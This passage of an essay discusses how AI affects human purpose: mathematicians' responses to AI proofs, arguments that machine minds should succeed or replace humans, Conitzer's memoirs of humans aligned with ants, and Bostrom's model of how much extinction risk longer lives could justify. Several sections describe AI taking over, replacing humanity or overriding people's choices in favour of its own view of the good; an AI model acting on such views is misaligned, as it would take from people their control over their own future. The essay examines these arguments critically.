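Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but said that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to mean that someone had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies now treat these problems as benchmarks, so they can solve them without anyone learning the ideas behind the solutions.

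Kevin Buzzard's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026) repeats an example from the Fields medallist Peter Scholze about elliptic curves, a kind of equation. Mathematicians look for elliptic curves with high rank, which roughly means a rich supply of solutions in fractions. The human discoverers of a curve of rank 29 explained the geometry behind it. The new curves of ranks 30 and 31 came without any such explanation, and Scholze thinks nobody really learned anything from them.

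If the medallists are right, the first premise of the futility argument is false for mathematics today, because people wanted to understand the mathematics themselves, and a machine that prints true statements hasn't given them that understanding.

Some mathematicians suspect that their colleagues are redefining the goal of mathematics because machines have overtaken them. Buzzard replies that William Thurston, a Fields medallist, was already arguing in 1994 that the aim was human understanding, and that experts have long known that prize-winning theorems bring new ideas with them. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees about the aim but criticises the profession. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that universities have spent decades hiring people by the length of their publication lists, and he thinks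 it would be odd to reward output for so long and then blame machines for being good at it. Collas (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calling theorems the residue of mathematical work and saying that the field's economics wrongly treated them as its product long before AI.

Doğan also asks why AI should become superb at proving theorems but stay bad at the rest of mathematics. This is the more serious problem for the medallists, because if next year's models explain the new elliptic curves better than any professor could, human mathematicians will no longer be needed to help people understand proofs.

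Struggling with a solved problem can still teach someone mathematics, as a childhood story from the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers suggests. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) describes how he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He worked out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and noticed a pattern. He made no progress on the theorem, but when a teacher later covered the same topic, he understood it much better for having tried. Students have always done exercises with the answers at the back of the book for the same reason. The struggle will remain useful at least until the deep redundancy described in the previous section, when a machine could put the understanding straight into a student's brain.

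Gowers refused to sign the declaration because he thinks it is wrong about what mathematicians want. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding mainly as a way to solve problems. He puts himself and many colleagues in the second group, and he doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is a mistake. They will find little comfort in the declaration. Someone who dreamed of settling a question that nobody could answer loses that chance if a machine answers it first, even if solving problems with known answers can still be fun, like doing a crossword with the answers on the next page.

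Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that studied how people find proofs, hoping to get computers to do the same. Language models learned to find proofs without the group's insights, and he admits that one of the main reasons for the work has gone. He still thinks the question of how humans find proofs is interesting and valuable.

### Grief and excitement

Hugo Duminil-Copin, another of the signatories, cried after OpenAI's October release and said, "They have annihilated my field of research." Buzzard knows a postdoc who is thinking of leaving mathematics. He also knows a doctoral student who was stuck on a step in a proof until ChatGPT solved it on the first attempt, which made the student wonder what the point was. Buzzard, though, wakes up every morning excited about the future of the field.

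In *Math, Beauty, and Ego*, an undergraduate who signs as A.T. (2026) suggests one way to explain the split. People do mathematics for its beauty and for their egos. AI takes away the pride of finding a proof first, but a proof is just as elegant if a machine finds it. People who love elegance have therefore lost little and may soon have far more to enjoy. They may have to wait for that, since Buzzard says that the deepest AI proofs have tended to come with a badly written paper or none.

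Steven Strogatz's grief doesn't fit either heading. He told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes wrote that later discoverers would add to his theorems. Strogatz feels that Archimedes was writing to people like him, and it upsets him to think that machines will now carry on a conversation that people have kept up for two thousand years. This bears on Bostrom's hope that people in a solved world will find purposes in traditions. Mathematicians could keep their tradition going by teaching and reading one another, but they could no longer leave a hard problem to their successors in the belief that only those successors could solve it.

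Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks there is nothing to mourn. In his response to the declaration, he writes that finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and that nobody misses it now that satellites do the job. The comparison works for people who needed to know where their ship was, but less well for people like Strogatz, who love the search itself.

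Nobody has counted how many mathematicians feel each way. The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures within five days, but people could sign out of anger about credit and rushed announcements without thinking their work had lost its point. The most vivid testimony also comes from the first weeks after a shock.

### Keeping the machines out

Some mathematicians now want rules like those of chess. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics promise not to publish AI-generated work and can also choose to give up AI in their research altogether. Scholze, a prominent member, says he will not use AI and will "die on that hill".

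If enough people joined the association, human mathematics could carry on as chess has. But a mathematician who refuses a computer's help might delay a theorem that an engineer or a doctor could use, whereas a chess player who refuses it deprives nobody. The mathematician's refusal is therefore a little like turning away the AI nanny. The conflict may be mild in practice, because machines could prove the useful theorems while the association's members worked on whatever they liked. Their mathematics would then be more like a game than it has been so far.

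Anyone who finds that hollow can still do something else. After retiring, Lee Sedol became a special professor at a Korean university, and in July 2026 he told business leaders that "conviction, philosophy and narrative" belong only to humans, as Jo (2026) reports in *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*. A disappointed mathematician can retrain as a nurse. Most chess players have jobs that other people need them to do, and their hobby may satisfy them partly because it isn't their only source of purpose. People in Bostrom's solved world would have no such work to turn to.

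Other differences make the present look worse than a solved world would be. Ken Ono, who left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 people at Berkeley that students might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. That is frightening for a student who has to pay rent, even if she would happily study prime numbers all her life without a career in it. If an aligned superintelligence shared its wealth, she would no longer fear for her rent and could find out how much of her distress had been about mathematics rather than money.

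## Whether biological humans should give way to machine minds

Losing a role to a machine doesn't make a person's life worth less than the machine's. Still, some people in the AI industry think machine minds could matter more than people, and a few would welcome a world in which machines took over. At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk answered that yes, he was pro-human, and the quarrel apparently ended their friendship. The story comes from Business Insider, as quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024).

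Musk has since become gloomier about which side will win. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* compares a 2014 post, in which he hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, with a 2025 post saying that it increasingly appears to be one. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and has nothing to do once the main system is running. Someone could make this prediction and still think the outcome would be a disaster. Page, by contrast, charged that preferring humans is a prejudice.

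He may have been partly right. If a machine can suffer, ignoring its pain because it runs on silicon is a moral mistake. That means machine lives may matter too, but it doesn't follow that human lives would matter less or that people should make way for machines.

### Sutton and Moravec on succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks that AIs, or people enhanced with AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that nobody governs humanity as a whole, so there is no consensus about how to run the world. He expects that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

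All four steps could be true even if the result were terrible, and Sutton accepts that some possible outcomes are bad. The last step also does not specify whom the most intelligent things would work for. An aligned superintelligence might control nearly everything on people's behalf, as a fund manager controls a client's savings without owning them.

Sutton has a separate reason for welcoming succession. People, animals and plants are replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. But people design AIs, and AIs will design other AIs. He ranks this shift from replication to design with the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life, and he thinks people should be proud of it. In *The future of AI*, a talk given the following February, Sutton (2026) called AI the universe's "inevitable next big step". But a later stage isn't necessarily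 better, since the burning out of all the stars will also be a major stage.

Sutton also told Patel that the current world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian who disliked the tsar in the 1900s would still have had good reason to ask what kind of change was on offer. Sutton's suggestion that people could choose to see AIs as their offspring didn't reassure Patel either. He said that the Nazis were human, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton agreed that any change should be voluntary, which is a large concession because most people might refuse.

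In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, foresaw a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he explained why this didn't trouble him. People inherit culture as well as genes, and he thought culture already held far more of the information that makes people what they are. Robots that could carry on the culture by themselves would be "the children of our minds", he wrote, and libraries could store the genes. This is some comfort to people who care mainly that human science and music continue, but less to those who want to be alive to enjoy them.

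Moravec, however, wanted humans to be able to stay on Earth and keep control of it. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he proposed taxing robot companies to pay every human a pension. Anyone who wanted to become a robot would have to give up the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a home in space. Life there would be rough, and more advanced minds might take those who left late apart for materials. He had few qualms about denying the vote even to vastly superior machines, since engineers could build them to enjoy serving. So he could call the machines a "worthy successor" without thinking that their superiority gave them a better claim to people's homes.

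### Minds that get more welfare from less

A more serious argument is that machine minds might turn resources into well-being more efficiently than any human can. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call such beings super-beneficiaries. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. If all that matters is the total amount of well-being, everyone should be sacrificed to the monster. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom think someone might actually build such a creature.

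A digital mind could be cheap to run, since it would need no food or housing. With enough hardware, it could think thousands of times faster than a brain, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. It might also enjoy those years more than a human would. Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could build a mind whose pleasures are as intense as the pain of the worst torture.

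The argument doesn't depend on pleasure being the only good. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, engineers could build minds with desires that are easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. If well-being consists in goods such as knowledge, friendship and virtue, a digital mind could know more than any human, keep up more friendships and never do anything wrong.

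The case for giving everything to such minds can be put like this:

1. Machine minds can have well-being.
2. Their well-being counts as much as the same amount of human well-being.
3. The same resources produce far more well-being in machine minds than in humans.
4. Resources are scarce, so whatever humans use, machine minds have to do without.
5. People ought to use resources in whatever way produces the most well-being in total.
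6. So people ought to leave all resources to machine minds, even if humanity then dies out.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian would have to conclude that biological humans should give way to machine minds once such minds existed and humans were no longer useful to them. They don't recommend this themselves.

An example with invented numbers shows how much more welfare digital minds could get than humans from the same energy. Suppose an island has 1,000 units of energy a year. A human uses 10 units a year and gets 1 point of welfare. A digital mind uses 1 unit. It runs ten times as fast as a human brain and enjoys each year of experience twice as much, so it gets 20 points in a calendar year.

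| Use of the energy | Humans | Digital minds | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for humans | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Half each | 50 | 500 | 10,050 |
| All for digital minds | 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Each human on the island gets 1 point from energy that could have given ten digital minds a total of 200 points. If only the total number of points matters, digital minds should replace every human on the island.

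The conclusion depends heavily on premise 5. Switching from total to average welfare wouldn't help the humans, because the average is also highest without them. The humans already living on the island would be safer if they had claims that greater total welfare could not override. The conclusion depends just as heavily on premise 1. If the digital minds feel nothing, and well-being requires feeling, then total welfare in the third row of the table is zero and the island should keep its 100 humans.

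On the total view, a superintelligence would not make premise 4 false just by making everyone rich. Software is easy to copy, so even if every existing digital mind had enough energy, any surplus that humans used could have run another happy mind instead. Energy therefore stays scarce until nobody can build any more such minds.

A year of human life is worth 1 point in every row, so none of these figures makes a human life worth less than before. Only the other possible uses of the energy have changed. Similarly, a patient in an expensive hospital bed doesn't become less valuable when someone discovers that the money could save ten people elsewhere.

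On another view, humans really would rank lower. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues some beings have a higher moral status than others, so the same amount of suffering matters more in some beings than in others. A machine mind might then have a higher status than any human. Other philosophers think humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. The table doesn't help decide between these views because it counts everyone's welfare equally.

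*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* makes a related complaint. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first advantage they list is that digital minds could multiply quickly. A million ordinary minds may together outweigh one human even though none of them does alone. If the island's digital minds were no faster or happier than people, ten of them could still live on the energy one human uses. The total view would still favour them, but only for the same reason it favours ten frugal humans over one extravagant one.

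### Rights and loyalties

People could avoid the problem by never creating such minds. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If so, nobody has a duty to fill the island with new minds, and people have a duty not to if it would harm those already there. Taken strictly, this principle has the awkward implication that nobody now has a moral reason to limit climate damage for future generations, because decisions about climate change affect which people will be born. A milder version would give existing people extra weight but not absolute priority. Neither version helps once the digital minds exist, because they are then existing people too.

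Alexander offers a defence that would still apply. Suppose an alien fleet is coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than humans, and they have hopes of their own. If humans could stop them with a computer virus, Alexander bets that even Page would want them to. He doesn't think this would be speciesist, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to want to stop English colonists from wiping them out. Everyone involved has rights to life, liberty and property, and being cleverer or happier doesn't entitle the aliens to violate them.

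Humans could still lose out without anyone attacking them. Suppose the islanders divide their 1,000 units equally, as a universal basic income would. With 100 humans, each gets 10 units and survives. If 900 digital minds then join the scheme, everyone gets 1 unit, which is plenty for a digital mind but too little to keep a human alive. The digital minds could also outvote the humans nine to one on any proposal to change the rules.

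Limits on copying could prevent this. They may look like discrimination, since most people think the state shouldn't tell citizens how many children to have. Shulman and Bostrom reply with a thought experiment in which a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Governments would soon restrict its use, perhaps by making parents put down a deposit for each child's upkeep. A person who could make adult copies of herself might have to share one vote with them. If these rules would be fair for humans, similar rules would be fair for software.

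People could also openly favour their own kind. States spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners, and few people think parents wrong their neighbours' children by feeding their own first. But people have used the same reasoning to defend racial oppression, so those who favour humans on this basis need to explain what makes this case different. If they answer that people owe more to members of their own community, their argument may stop favouring humans once AIs belong to those communities too. An AI that has worked with someone for ten years might have a stronger claim on her than a human stranger on another continent.

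Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing such policies against the principle that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, whatever material they run on. Under this principle, it is wrong to hold a mind in contempt for being either digital or biological.

### Two stories about a world without people

Alexander tells two stories about AI replacing humanity. In the hopeful one, AIs like the friendlier robots of science fiction live peacefully with people for a while, and some people become cyborgs and join them in settling the galaxy. The other humans stay on Earth or gradually die out, perhaps because they preferred sexbots to relationships. The AIs remember them fondly. They squabble over politics, put up monuments to great robots and make art that no human could understand. In the grim story, an AI that wants only paperclips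 kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious and has no interest in art or philosophy.

Many readers will feel some sympathy for the successors in the first story and none for the one in the second. Whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity is therefore hard to answer without a description of the AI. A society of conscious beings who care about one another could preserve much of what people value, even if it looked very strange, while the paperclip maker would preserve none of it. But a person can greatly prefer the robots to the paperclips and still think that killing people to make room for the robots would be murder.

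An aligned superintelligence wouldn't destroy humanity to make paperclips, but humans could still die out without anyone being forced, simply by choosing to stop having children, and leave happy machines behind. On some views, nothing would have gone wrong, because no one's rights would have been violated and the machines would be happy. Someone who thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake would disagree, much as a person might mourn a language whose last speakers were content to switch to another.

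The hopeful story also depends on the robots having an inner life, which nobody knows how to check. Alexander suspects that consciousness might arise in only a few of the useful ways to process information. If so, a civilization could stop being conscious without becoming less capable, and its members might write touching poems without feeling anything.

Doubt about whether the digital minds are conscious doesn't by itself defeat the argument about welfare. On the island, they would have 200 times as much welfare as the humans if they were conscious, so a person who cared only about the expected total would favour them if the chance of that were above 0.5%. With a bigger ratio, a smaller chance would be enough. Most people would hesitate to risk everyone's life on this calculation, and they don't need to if humans and machines can both survive.

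Another argument for waiting comes from an open letter, updated by Chakrabarti (2025), that asks future AIs to spare humanity. The letter argues, among other things, that AIs will know much more later. Keeping people alive leaves the choice open, whereas bringing back an extinct species and its ecosystem would be difficult, if it were possible at all. The letter is meant for an AI that is indifferent to people, but this argument applies equally to humans who feel sure that machines deserve the future.

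### One part in ten thousand

Machine minds might lose almost nothing by sparing humanity. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Measured by total welfare, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries. They think it could also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer.

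On the island as it stands, the split would be a disaster, because the humans' 0.01% share of 1,000 units would be a tenth of a unit, and each human needs ten. But if machines raised the supply a millionfold, the humans' share would be 100,000 units. Each of the 100 islanders could then use 1,000 units a year, a hundred times what they live on now. The compromise therefore depends on growth, and humans would need a larger share until the supply had grown enough.

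A strict utilitarian would still object to the missing 0.01%. But a utilitarian who thinks they might be wrong about ethics, or who wants to avoid a war with humans, has a reason to accept the split. Societies already do similar things. Shulman and Bostrom mention that people protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

The harder problem is making the arrangement last when the machines vastly outnumber people and think much faster. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. This is close to Moravec's idea of robots that enjoy serving, and it raises the same worry. Hardly anyone objects when parents teach their children to respect their elders, but many more people would object if parents edited their children's genes to guarantee that respect.

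### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit says he thinks belief in succession spreads because it is comforting, and that it can spread whether or not it is true. He points out that most people building powerful AI know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe. They also want to see themselves as good people, and they may be sad that machines will outdo them. If they believe AIs are humanity's worthy heirs, they can see themselves as heroes and feel proud instead of sad.

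Some in the industry seem to find the prospect of machine minds replacing biological humans cheering. Spinney (2026) reports in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* that, according to one guest's paraphrase, the host of a Silicon Valley dinner marvelled that those present were the last generation who would need to think about having biological children.

Kulveit's account is plausible, but it can't show that successionism is false, and he says he mostly sets that question aside. People also like to hear that they are special and that nobody will ever replace them, so a successionist could explain away belief in human worth just as easily.

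His direct objections, which he puts in an appendix, are stronger. He argues that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then write as if they had shown that the form now approaching is good. He adds that people are far less wise than they could become, so any decision to hand over the world should be left to a wiser humanity. Most people also want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted to replace humanity soon would have to force or trick them.

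### Humans who serve ants

Even if machines never replaced people, it is hard to say what a good superintelligence would do with beings so far below it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer puts humans in the superintelligence's place. He writes seven short memoirs by humans who are aligned with ants, meaning they do what the ants would want in the ants' own terms.

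The humans repeatedly fail to protect the ants. In the first memoir, they build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but they never study disease, so they can only watch when the ants start dying. In the second, they get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they breed the animals on huge farms and release them next to the colonies. Later humans understand the fungus that is killing the ants, but they are only allowed to take actions an ant could recognise, which rules out an antifungal drug.

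The humans in the sixth memoir have more freedom. They have filled Mars and many other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety. The ants stay on Earth in unaltered ant hills and don't know what a planet is. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and has decided that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

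Conitzer takes no position on whether superintelligent AI should serve people at all. Readers may find the sixth memoir wasteful because a whole galaxy of scientists stands guard over some insects, and that reaction resembles the intuition behind succession. If the guards have lives of their own, they should surely get to do other things too, but they could do so and still leave the ants their hill, which takes up very little of the galaxy.

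The seventh memoir suggests a subtler way for humans to lose. If the council can't find out what ants want, it may fall back on its own view of what is good for them, and a superintelligence might do the same with people. Conitzer thinks this would be less worrying if moral realism were true, meaning that there are facts about right and wrong for the AI to discover. But he asks whether people would accept those facts if the right thing were to fill the universe with a society of lizards and let humanity slowly die out.

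An AI that served only the moral truth might replace biological humans with machine minds. An aligned one could tell people about the lizards, but it would have to leave the decision to them. Those it convinced could give up only their own share of the world.

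## A life of 1,400 years

An aligned superintelligence could cure ageing without turning anyone into a machine, so people who kept their bodies and their share of the world might live for a very long time. Bostrom (2026) estimated how long in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He also asked what risk of disaster would be worth taking for lives that long, and for that question he did not assume that alignment would succeed.

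### Where the figure comes from

In rich countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. The risk now climbs steeply with age, but Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine could hold it at about 0.07% for life. If the yearly risk of death never changes, the average remaining lifespan in years is one divided by that risk, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. A yearly risk of 0.07% therefore gives an average of about 1,400 years.

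A woman of 900 would be no more likely to die in the coming year than a woman of 30, so deaths would be spread over many centuries rather than clustered around 1,400. About 7% of people would die within the first century and half within about 970 years, while more than a third would live past 1,400.

The figure is only illustrative. He admitted in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily. He calls it conservative because a superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections.

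### How much risk a long life could justify

The simplest version of the model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. (Global life expectancy is roughly 73, the median age is a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference.) Let x be the probability that a launch kills everyone at once. If it doesn't, people live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore increases the number of years that people can expect to live if

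(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x has to be below about 97%.

The same reasoning works for other lifespans, and for lives that get better as well as longer. It needs four symbols:

- m₀ is a person's yearly probability of dying without superintelligence.
- m₁ is the yearly probability of dying after a successful launch.
- q₀ is how good a year of life is without superintelligence.
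- q₁ is how good a year of life is after a successful launch.

Average remaining life is one divided by the yearly probability of dying. Multiplying by quality gives q₀/m₀ without superintelligence and (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ with it. Launching is better if the second amount is larger, which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the ceiling is again 97% if quality of life stays the same, and 98.6% if life also becomes twice as good.

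These ceilings are high because 1,400 is much larger than 40. If superintelligence improved medicine but failed to stop ageing, and people gained only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and x would have to be below 33%.

Even a 33% risk to everyone's life is startling, but Bostrom argues that the alternative isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares our situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

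### Discounting, quality and diminishing value

So far every year has counted equally, but many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, so each year counts about 3% less than the one before. An average of 1,400 years then counts as only 33 present years and the ordinary 40 years count as 18, which lowers the ceiling on x to 44%. Even an endless life would count as only 33 years, so it hardly matters whether the true figure is 1,400 or a billion.

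If life after the launch is twice as good, the ceiling goes back up to 72%. But extra life may be worth less to people who already expect a lot of it. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, even though it wouldn't change their expected number of years. Using a typical estimate from health economics, Bostrom assumes that doubling the total amount of life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable, which lowers the ceiling to 61%.

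| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counting equally | 97% |
| 60 years, all counting equally | 33% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| As above, and life becomes twice as good | 72% |
| As above, and extra life has diminishing value | 61% |

Developers could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by two percentage points. During that year about 2.5% of people die, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which also comes to about two percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year lowers it by five points and the loss from deaths is little more than one point, so the best delay is over nine years.

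Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks they should reach the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, because they can learn most about its safety once they can test the real system. He adds that his models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

### The people outside the calculation

The model counts only people who are alive now. If a launch kills everyone, the model subtracts the years those people would have had, but nothing for their unborn descendants. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, was surprised by this because Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who could live in the far future. Bostrom states the restriction openly, but Haggstrom thinks it lets him disown reckless conclusions that policymakers may take literally.

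In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethical view, and has written whole papers that take future generations into account. That approach is reasonable, but another commenter noticed that he presents the comparison with surgery as simply the right one, without saying that it depends on leaving those generations out, since a failed operation kills only the patient.

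Even a little concern for future people makes the best delay much longer. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay went from eight months to 11 years. The risk would be about 6% after 11 years, compared with 19% after eight months, and people alive today could still expect more than 1,000 years of life.

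People alive now also want things that a count of good years leaves out. Jan Kulveit, the researcher who criticised successionism, mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom answered that concern for children is a reason to wait, but concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry, so the two roughly cancel. His answer doesn't address concern for generations not yet born. Haggstrom suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life.

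Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent. A heart patient agrees to the operation, whereas launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. He thinks developers should first have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint by saying that calculating the consequences of a choice doesn't settle who should make it. That is true, but it doesn't explain how developers could justify the risk to someone who refuses it.

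People would also have different reasons to support or oppose a launch. Suppose the medical student has 60 years left, her grandmother has ten, and both discount the future at 3%. The highest risk worth taking is about 34% for the student and 76% for her grandmother, so a launch with a 50% risk would be a good bet only for the grandmother. Bostrom accepts that their interests conflict, and thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have less to lose and can't wait.

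An average also doesn't show who gets the benefit. One commenter asked why everyone should expect the treatment, when perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would receive it. The average person would then gain less than five hours, and hardly any risk would be worth taking. Another commenter imagined deliberately killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The simplest model rates this no worse than a 97% chance that everyone dies, but almost everybody would find it monstrous. Bostrom answered that 97% was the point at which a launch stops raising life expectancy, not a risk he meant to call acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may be wrong in ways that allowing a risky technology to go ahead is not.

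The weakest part of the model may be its treatment of ordinary medicine. If human researchers cured ageing without superintelligence, m₀ would fall to the same level as m₁. With equal quality, the ceiling would then be 1 − 1, or zero, and nobody would have to gamble to live for 1,400 years. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years. A commenter complained that he models progress in AI safety in detail but never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, but he gave no probability.

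### Does abundance make life cheap?

A superintelligence that gave people centuries of life would probably make them rich as well. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) gives an economic reason to think they would value life more, even though things usually become cheaper when there are plenty of them. Americans devoted 5.2% of their resources to health care in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000, and the paper attributes the rise to people getting tired of more consumption much faster than they get tired of more life. A third car adds little to a year in which someone already has two, but an extra year gives her more time to enjoy everything she owns.

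The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let c be what a person consumes in a year and u(c) the well-being she gets from that year, with death counting as zero. An extra year of life adds u(c). One more unit of consumption adds u′(c), the rate at which well-being rises with consumption. A year of life is therefore worth u(c)/u′(c) units of consumption. Hall and Jones use the formula

u(c) = b + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

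where b is a basic value of being alive and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal.

Suppose γ is 2 and b is 4. Then u(c) = 4 − 1/c, and a year of life is worth 4c² − c. A person who consumes 1 unit a year would give up 3 units for another year of life, or three times her yearly consumption. If her consumption rises tenfold, she would give up 390 units, or 39 times her yearly consumption. In general, the value of a year grows faster than consumption whenever γ is above 1, and Hall and Jones think it probably is. In their model, the best level of health spending is typically above 30% of the economy by the middle of this century.

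Spending more on health makes sense only if it extends life. Hall and Jones say that if medicine could not keep anyone alive past 100, health spending would stop rising once people lived that long. A superintelligence that could stop ageing would remove that limit.

The 390 units overstate how much better the rich woman's life has become. They measure what she would trade for another year, which is so much partly because an extra unit is now worth almost nothing to her. Her well-being in a year rises only from 3 to 3.9. The model also leaves out work and purpose. If being unneeded made life emptier and cut b from 4 to 1, she would still trade 90 units for another year, far more than when she was poor, but her well-being in that year would be only 0.9. Hall and Jones therefore give a good reason to think that abundance alone doesn't make life less valuable. Whether being unneeded does is a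 separate question, and the answer depends on how much of the value described in *Deep Utopia* people would really find.

### Is there a point at which a life is full?

All these calculations assume that a 300-year-old would still benefit from another year of life. Some people think that dying at 40 is a tragedy but that living far beyond 70 adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. If it is right, most of the 1,400 years are worth almost nothing and there is much less reason to take risks for them.

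He suspects that people who hold this view are thinking about frailty. At 90, a person today often has pain, few surviving friends and little to look forward to, and rejuvenation would change that. Even now, old people tend to value their remaining time more than others expect. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated how reluctant they were.

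This is good evidence that 80 years of life isn't enough to satisfy people, but it is weak evidence about whether 800 years would be, because no one has lived that long.

### The Makropulos case

The best-known argument that a very long life would eventually go bad comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. In a 1973 essay, he discussed a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek about a singer, Elina Makropulos, who took an elixir of life at the age of 42 and has stayed that age for 300 years. She is bored, cold and indifferent to everyone, and she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

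Williams thought that some desires matter only if a person is going to be alive anyway. For instance, someone who expects to live until Friday would rather not have a toothache on Thursday. Other desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or to see her daughter grow up, give her a reason to stay alive. Williams called these categorical desires. He thought that death is a misfortune for anyone who still has them, but Makropulos had none left.

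Williams argued that she was not just unlucky. If the medical student keeps the same character for ever, only so many things can matter to her, and given enough time she will have done them all and will stop caring. If her character instead keeps changing, so that she always finds something new to care about, she will avoid boredom but lose the desires that make her want to live now. Someone with quite different aims will enjoy the future she hoped for, and he doubted that her present desires gave her any reason to want that.

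According to *When Death Comes Too Late* (Hauskeller, 2021), most critics have rejected this argument. One of the most influential is the American philosopher John Martin Fischer, who distinguishes pleasures that run out from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can do it may never want to climb it again. But people may tire of good food, music, sex or prayer for an evening, and the pleasure comes back if they leave enough time in between.

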